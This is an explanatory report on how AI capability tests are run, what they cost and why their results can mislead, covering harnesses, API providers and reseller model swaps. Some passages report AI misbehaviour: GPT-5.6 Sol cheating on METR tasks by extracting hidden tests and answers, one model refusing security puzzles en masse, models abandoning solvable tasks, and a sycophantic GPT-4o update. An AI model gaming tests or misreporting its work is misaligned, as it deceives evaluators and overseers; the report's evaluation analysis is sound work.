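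A tester can't know in advance which of these cases applies, but can run the same tasks at several limits and see whether the score is still rising. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at high limits, when agents spend tokens on runs they have already ruined. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for measuring what a success costs, though harder tasks may need a higher limit.

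### People take longer than models

A claim that an agent can do "a day's work" depends on someone having timed people doing the same work. METR did this for RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. Human experts made 71 attempts, or up to 568 hours of skilled labour. Longer tasks cost more. If three programmers each spent 40 hours on one task at $100 an hour, that human baseline would cost $12,000, almost as much as all 250 agent runs in the worked example.

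METR therefore has few long tasks with measured human times, which helps explain why its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a very wide confidence interval. Running the agent more often would not fix this, because the missing measurements are of people. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because once they can finish most of the tasks with human times, METR needs longer tasks and has to find experts with several free days to do them.

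The slowest tests measure how much a model helps a person. Developers and governments worry that AI could help beginners make dangerous viruses, and models score well on written questions about laboratory work. To test whether models help beginners do the work itself, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks based on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the final product.

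There were 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. At an illustrative rate of $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, the materials or the researchers' time.

Only 4 people with AI and 5 without it completed the core sequence of tasks, too few for the trial to rule out a considerable benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were 7% and 5%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but anything from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement was plausible.

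A developer can release several models in the time it takes to test one properly on people. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues started with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 towards the end. By the time the results were published on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. The trial is still good evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models, which is the scope given in its title. But a reader who wanted to know about the newest models at that point had to guess how much had changed, and a new trial would have taken months as well.

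### Ways to spend less

A tester who only wants to know which model is better can often drop most of the questions. HELM, a large collection of question sets from Stanford, cost up to $10,926 per model when it appeared in 2022. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed its results and found that 100 to 200 times less computation put the models in nearly the same order. A small share of HELM's tens of thousands of questions is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one. Many claims about frontier models, however, compare closely ranked models, such as the top two. HELM was unreliable for these comparisons even with the full set of questions, because models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places.

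Agent tests can be shortened much less. They usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task takes a whole run. Results also depend on the harness, so earlier agents' results are less useful for predicting the next agent's. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. If a share $p$ of agents solve a task, the information it gives about which agent is better is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when half of them solve it and less than 0.05 when 95% do. The method removed 44–70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a saving of 2 to 3.5 times. The shortened tests still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

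Ndzomga's method was much worse at predicting agents' scores than their rankings, especially for agents with an unfamiliar harness. It can therefore help to check a claim that model A beats model B, but not a claim that A succeeds 60% of the time. It also removes the tasks that few earlier agents could solve, which matter most for a claim about a new capability. A tester who has written new tasks can't use it until several agents have attempted them.

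Testers can also save money by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but checking the results along the way makes false alarms more likely. If two models are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials that requires stronger evidence at every check, so that the total risk stays at 5%. On a collection of image and language benchmarks, stopping when the margin reached 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%.

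AISI has published a free tool that reduces the number of test runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise. In nine trials on exam questions and writing tasks, it cut 57–97% of the planned runs, and scores changed by 0.6 points on average. As a precaution for rare successes, the tool requires a much more precise estimate before it stops when the measured rate is below 1%.

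These savings come mainly from tests that were larger than they needed to be. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that telling two closely matched models apart may take almost the full benchmark. For agents, the bigger problem is the shortage of tasks. At a score near 60%, a margin of error of 2.5 points takes almost 1,500 tasks, so a tester with 50 can't get close to that precision. The tester can still run fewer repeats by stopping work on tasks once their results are clear.

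### Will it get cheaper to wait?

Frontier tests are getting more expensive even though AI is getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the benchmarks on the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen because the best models use far more tokens. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much. The estimates are shaky for software, where the data on falling prices include only 13 points and are compatible with no fall at all.

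Reasoning models can cost much more to test than earlier models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis paid $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. o1 produced eight times as many tokens, and each token cost about three times as much.

Someone who can't afford the $14,000 test could wait. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, testing the same level of capability would cost between $1,400 and $2,800 a year later, though most of that saving would come from using a different model. They found only one case of a company changing the price of an existing closed model, so the original would probably cost as much to test as before, if it's still available. The cheaper test could confirm that AI systems can now do the task, but not that the model in the announcement could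 do it at the time.

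## What must a tester know to get a valid result?

A tester can spend $14,000 on 250 runs and still get the wrong result. The tester has to choose the tasks, write the prompt, set up the model and its computer, and decide what counts as a success. Most mistakes in these steps make a capable model look incapable. A few, such as leaving the answers where the model can find them, make it look more capable than it is.

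### What elicitation involves

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the main techniques for eliciting a model's best performance. A tester can ask the model to break the task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, put it in a harness that lets it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Without them, a new model can look like one trained with a fraction of the computation.

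The protocol is a checklist for the institute's own teams. Before the main experiment, they choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They then try the known prompting techniques, check that the model uses its tools properly, and fix any obvious failures. The checklist also covers data leakage, which happens when, for example, a tester adjusts a prompt until it works on twenty tasks and then reports the score on the same twenty. That score will be too high. The teams write up their results in a common format and include the techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

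A tester needs more than a checklist to get a valid result. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often don't carry over from one model or task to another.

### Tasks, prompts and settings

The tasks have to match the claim. For tests made of written questions, the AI Security Institute wants each question to be relevant to the risk under study, to reflect the relevant user's point of view, and to show whether the model can deal with something new. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can maintain a shop's software learns little from programming puzzles, even hard ones. The tester also has to make sure every task has a solution, which researchers at Apple failed to do in a case described below.

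The wording of the prompt matters less than many users expect, at least on simple tests. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI looked at four widely used programs for running it and found four different prompts and three different default temperatures. It then tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything. On tests of agents, the prompt can have a large effect.

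Technical settings are easier to get wrong because the mistakes aren't visible. Many developers accept requests in a standard format that OpenAI introduced, which saves testers from writing separate code for each model. But this format may not support everything a model can do. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard format. A setting may also have less effect than its name suggests. In one experiment, the AI Security Institute set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models it tested, but two of them still hardly reasoned.

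### Two harnesses, two scores

The harness usually affects results more than the prompt does. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI recommends a simple, standard harness to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. It warns against customising the harness for each model in a comparison, because the tester may end up tuning it to the test.

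The effect can be much larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the player's efficiency with a human baseline rather than measuring the share of games completed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

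GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to ARC Prize's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old text, used compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long record. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

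When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published its results from two harnesses, both run on a separate, private set of games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

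Astra scored 62.7% when it played under the same minimal conditions as every other model and had to decide for itself what to remember, and 99.9% when it used two memory features that its developer designed for it. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score is closer to what a customer would get. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with another company's model.

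Astra's reasoning effort also differed between the two runs, but that explains very little of the gap. The 62.7% came from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from "high". At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% there and 35.2% in the Standard harness.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

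### The computer the agent works on

Engineers at Anthropic found that their Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that their system stopped a task as soon as the agent exceeded its recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. As many as 6% of the engineers' tasks were failing for technical reasons, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

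The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six sets of limits on computing resources. Without limits, it scored 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources prevented crashes but didn't significantly change the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that, the agent could solve some problems using methods that tighter limits had made impossible. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. Under tight limits, the computer runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. A model that programs the mathematics from scratch can succeed on the same computer.

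Memory alone had a smaller effect in a test on SWE-bench, where a fivefold increase added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead below 3 points on an agent benchmark unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. It also noticed that success rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because its API was slower when traffic was heavy, though it hasn't measured this.

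### What counts as a success?

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, but it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted runs with cheating.

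| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest would be nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

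A cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so METR is making an assumption whether it counts the run as a failure, as it normally does, or as a success. Leaving the run out isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more.

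METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester may cause some of the cheating unintentionally. METR's November 2026 results include longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of tasks at the top of the range, but someone still has to decide what to do with cheated runs.

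### Reading the transcripts

Testers can find cheating and many more ordinary problems by reading transcripts. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 security puzzles ten times. Many transcripts were more than 10,000 words long. The researchers read a sample and measured the length and make-up of the whole set. They then checked a subset more closely by searching for telling phrases and having another language model label the messages.

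One model had an oddly large number of very long transcripts. About 30% of its runs lasted some 800 messages, and in those runs 95% of its messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Each of these runs was scored as an ordinary failure. Because the model hadn't tried to solve those puzzles, the institute concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to.

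Other models started work but later gave up. They declared the puzzle impossible, asked the user for help, or wrote long farewell messages and stopped using their tools. Whenever a model sent a message without using a tool, the harness automatically replied with a standard prompt to carry on. The researchers think different wording in this prompt and the initial instructions might have led some models to use their tools more often. A tester who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to try different wording.

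### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a paper that many readers took as proof that AI models can't really reason. Critics soon found mistakes in it, and others found mistakes in the criticism.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. Puzzles suit this purpose because a researcher can make them harder one step at a time and a program can check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway stop. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move without tools.

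Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

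A widely shared reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of which Claude Opus wrote. It made three main objections:

- The list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is so long that models hit their output limit, or stop early to avoid hitting it.
- Some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs can't get across. The Apple team had counted every failure to do so against the models.
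- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy.

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs. It argues that the conclusion stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

The argument about output limits was much weaker. An early version of the reply assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which they don't, and it misstated the token count for each move. At the corrected figure of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued instead that models choose to stop early. That could explain an unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues point out that with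 eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

Asking for a program changes the task. Methods for solving the Tower of Hanoi are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model can write the program from memory. This shows that the model can reproduce the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of moves step by step. Lawsen also says he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

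He later said, according to The Decoder, that the reply was a joke full of errors and that he was surprised how many people took it seriously. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that people were still sharing it as a convincing rebuttal. Even so, the reply's point about River Crossing was correct.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To address the objection about long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. In River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have a solution, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few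 sequences of moves work. The Apple team had used the number of pairs to measure difficulty, but these results show that it was a poor guide.

The re-tests left open why models fail on the Tower of Hanoi. One possibility is that they make occasional slips, as a person copying out a long list of numbers would. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing the puzzle is

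$$p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.99 solves about 73% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate can cause a sudden collapse in the success rate. If errors were ten times rarer, the collapse would come only about three disks later.

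*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were accumulating. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve, although the method is the same.

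Newer models have shown the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, once the puzzles reached a certain size. They take the abruptness as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But the formula above, which also appears in their paper, produces an abrupt drop from a steady error rate alone. To tell the explanations apart, a test has to record what kind of mistake the model makes. *LEAD* (2026) does this by having the model report the new position after every move, which shows whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

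The study by Utsho and colleagues came out before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, but it also requires a model to plan and carry out long sequences of moves under strict rules, which it must first discover. In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan, though it doesn't show how many disks Astra could manage by hand.

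The two sides also disagreed about tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to work by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when ChatGPT comes with a tool for running code. Whether to allow tools depends on the claim being tested. A claim that a model can follow a procedure unaided for a thousand steps has to be tested without code. But if a company claims that its product can solve such puzzles, taking away the code means testing a different product. Even very long puzzles can be solved with enough support from other software. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a purpose-built system that completed more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi without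 a mistake.

### Skill and bias

Experienced testers have some tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. Other knowledge is easy to pass on once someone has noticed it. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up the Codex harness. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, a programmer can keep the model's reasoning by adding one item to each request. The difficult part was suspecting the harness after seeing a low score and knowing what to look for in the transcripts. OpenAI says it had seen the same thing before on another benchmark.

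It is unclear how much practice improves results. Epoch AI and ARC Prize measured differences between setups, not between people, and a beginner with good instructions could copy the better setup. Researchers could test the effect of practice directly by giving newcomers the same model, tasks and budget, randomly assigning half of them to several weeks of practice, and comparing the results. The effect would probably differ between a chatbot, which needs little setup, and an agent with dozens of settings.

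Testers shouldn't always use as much skill as they can. The AI Security Institute adapts its elicitation to the kind of attacker it has in mind, because attackers differ in expertise and computing power. A score that a specialist gets after two months of work is good evidence of what the model can do, but poor evidence of what an ordinary customer will get from it next week.

Skilled insiders are also biased. OpenAI's engineers examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because the score seemed too low. If it had been surprisingly high, they might not have looked as hard, and would then have missed errors in their favour. To show that Sol was good at games, OpenAI also listed several it had beaten in other harnesses, but the list doesn't show how many others it had lost. Programmers who have used an agent every day for a year have a similar bias. They have learned which jobs it does well, and those are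 the jobs they think of when asked for a fair test.

OpenAI may still have been right about the harness. It recommended settings that it already used in its own products, and when ARC Prize ran Astra with the same features on games outside the public set, the score rose there too. This independent result is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own because OpenAI did not choose the games.

A smaller test can divide the work in the same way. For the shop's stock-keeping software, the sceptic would choose the twenty faults and keep them secret. The enthusiast would practise on other faults from the same program, and could adjust the prompt, the harness and the computer for as long as the budget allowed. Neither could change anything once the real runs began.

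## What can be tested through a cloud API, and what stays hidden?

An API lets anyone with a payment card test a model too large to run themselves. A program can send the shop's twenty faults to the model overnight, three times each, log every prompt and reply, and repeat the test a month later. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agent tests this way. Testers can fix the tasks, the prompt and the harness in advance, but they don't control the rest of the experiment, which runs on computers they can't inspect.

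### What happens to a request

At each step of a repair, the harness sends a request containing the record of the run, a model name and some settings. The tester can log everything up to this point.

Many testers access models through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, offers models from many providers through one account and discloses which provider handles a request, but other resellers don't disclose this. An intermediary can drop a setting, cut the reply short or pass the request to a cheaper model, and the tester sees only the text that comes back.

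The model name in an API request refers to a service, which may change while the name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what can affect the answer besides the model's weights. The provider may put its own instructions before the tester's text, screen the request for misuse, or change the sampling settings, software or hardware. Two customers who use the same model name can get different versions because of a trial or a regional rule. An API test therefore measures the whole service, which makes it better suited to checking claims about what customers get than claims about the model itself.

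The provider may also have compressed the model through quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. This saves memory and often makes the model faster. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on several open-weight models. A large Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a broad set of exam questions before compression and 77.8% after it. A much smaller Llama 3 model fell from about 20% to 15% on mathematics problems. A user would not be able to see either change in a single reply.

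With most closed reasoning models, the tester pays for the model's reasoning but can read at most a summary of it. The harness can pass the hidden reasoning back to the model at the next step, as OpenAI recommended for ARC-AGI-3, but the tester still can't read it. If the agent submits a bad repair, the tester can see the commands it ran, but not whether it misread the fault report or made a mistake halfway through. Some cheating leaves traces in the submitted code, which is how METR could describe what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. But an agent that remembers the repair from its training data may leave no trace outside its reasoning.

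The API's reply includes a token count and, from some providers, the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Outsiders can identify a model much better from these numbers than from its prose. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's API could return probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none. Several large providers had also restricted a setting for adjusting token probabilities after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities.

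### Same weights, different scores

Epoch AI measured how much the choice of provider affects a model's benchmark score. It ran five open-weight models, including gpt-oss, GLM-4.6 and two versions of Kimi K2, on GPQA-Diamond through a range of providers. It kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through Together and Fireworks, but less than 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

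This is an unusually clean experiment because the weights should be the same everywhere. If GLM-4.6 were bad at science questions, it would have scored badly with every provider. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because with four runs on the same 198 questions, the margin of error from run to run is about 3 percentage points.

Most of the causes that Epoch AI found were mundane:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.
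- Some returned empty or cut-off answers, or enforced a lower token limit than they advertised.
- A few replies took longer than the ten minutes the test allowed.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning setting that OpenRouter was supposed to pass on, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. On its public leaderboard, it normally clears such errors before it reports a score. The lowest scores therefore partly measure unreliable service, and a tester who read the error log would have noticed some of the trouble. The lost reasoning setting was harder to spot because it produced no error message. The route mattered too. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI contacted it directly, but was among the providers with rejected requests and cut-off answers when reached through OpenRouter.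 (OpenRouter paid for the usage on its platform, though the results hardly flatter it.)

Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Independent testers want to publish soon after a release, when faults in the service are most likely to make the model look weak.

Someone who gets 40% from one provider of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, can try another provider and find that the model is capable of 80%. A closed model is harder to check this way because its developer runs the main API and perhaps a few large cloud companies offer it under contract. An outsider whose score is far below the announced one often has nothing to compare it with except the announced score, which is the claim being tested.

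### The same name on another day

Developers often sell a model under two kinds of name. In its API, OpenAI can point "gpt-4o" to a newer version, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should always mean the version from that date. Repeatable tests need the dated name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users, and withdrew it within four days. ChatGPT showed the same "GPT-4o" label throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

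A dated model name does not guarantee a fixed configuration. OpenAI's API has returned a short code with each reply, which the company says identifies the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names, four of them dated. Replies under the steadiest name, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, carried 37 different codes, and those under "gpt-4.1" carried 223. No single code accounted for more than 19% of the replies under any name.

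A new code may mean only that a different type of computer handled the request, so the codes don't show that OpenAI changed the models hundreds of times. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and an outsider can't tell the harmless changes from the important ones. Testers are also losing this clue, because OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer API.

Outsiders can still compare a model with its own past behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model's parameters have changed since an earlier date, and aims to use few enough queries for regular monitoring. A cruder method is to repeat a few fixed tasks at the beginning and end of a long evaluation. Both methods can reveal a change, but they can't show which version the developer's announcement was about.

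Sometimes the developer doesn't know that its service has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

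Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This fault depended on irrelevant details such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic needed weeks to find these faults even with full access to its own servers, so an outsider with 250 runs had little chance of finding them.

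Such a fault could also distort test statistics. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. An agent's run consists of many follow-up requests, so some runs may have been degraded almost from start to finish while others were unaffected. Anyone who tested Sonnet 4 at the end of August might have attributed the difference to chance or to hard tasks.

Anthropic stated in its account that it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, which outsiders can't check. The rest of the account is more credible than most company statements because it's embarrassing to Anthropic and gives dates and percentages that the company could have withheld.

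When a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat old tests on it or run new ones to settle disputes about its scores. At most, they can regrade saved transcripts, so testers should keep these in full as well as the scores.

### How to catch a substitute

A dishonest provider could charge for one model and deliver a cheaper one. This matters for research because many scientists can't use the official APIs, and some use unofficial resellers instead. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17.

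The team tested three of these resellers closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Zhang and colleagues note that such a test is probabilistic and that a mismatch doesn't prove intent. Still, some of those 187 papers may report results for a model their authors never used.

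Asking a model for its name doesn't help identify it. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a hidden instruction can make any model claim to be another. Running a familiar benchmark isn't reliable either, because a provider can recognise the questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Statistical tests do better, and a program can learn to recognise different models by their style with about 98% accuracy. However, Cai and colleagues found that such programs did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed version. They also tried comparing a batch of the provider's replies with a batch from the genuine model. This test repeatedly shuffles the replies into two random batches and checks whether the original batches differ more than the random ones do. When only a fifth of the provider's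 replies came from the compressed model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

A tester who has the weights can examine each reply more closely. The company TokenRhythm Technologies describes one method in *API-TAIL* (2026). The tester's own copy of the model reads the reply and calculates how surprising each token is. Let $s_t$ be the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the surprise the copy would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. The score for the whole reply is

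$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A genuine reply should score near zero and rarely above 3. Honest providers shift all the scores together when they use a different temperature or discourage repetition, usually without saying so. The method therefore first finds the temperature that brings the batch's average score back to about zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3.

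TokenRhythm simulated a provider that replaced 10% of replies with those of a substitute model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API fees, the method detected the fraud 99% of the time in the median case. Its false-alarm rate was no more than 7% for any of 26 apparently honest services. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the method almost never detected the swap in replies of ordinary length.

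TokenRhythm also compared its method with the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which caught none of the 10% substitutions once it had to tolerate the same variety of honest settings. TokenRhythm adapted and ran the older method itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, but they can check a reseller against the official API. Tian studied resellers that answer the first four turns of a conversation with the genuine model and then switch to a substitute. Later turns cost the most, so switching saves the reseller more than half the bill. The substitute also picks up the genuine model's style from the earlier turns. When the switch was from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek, the detection rate of a style-recognition program fell from 97% to 72%.

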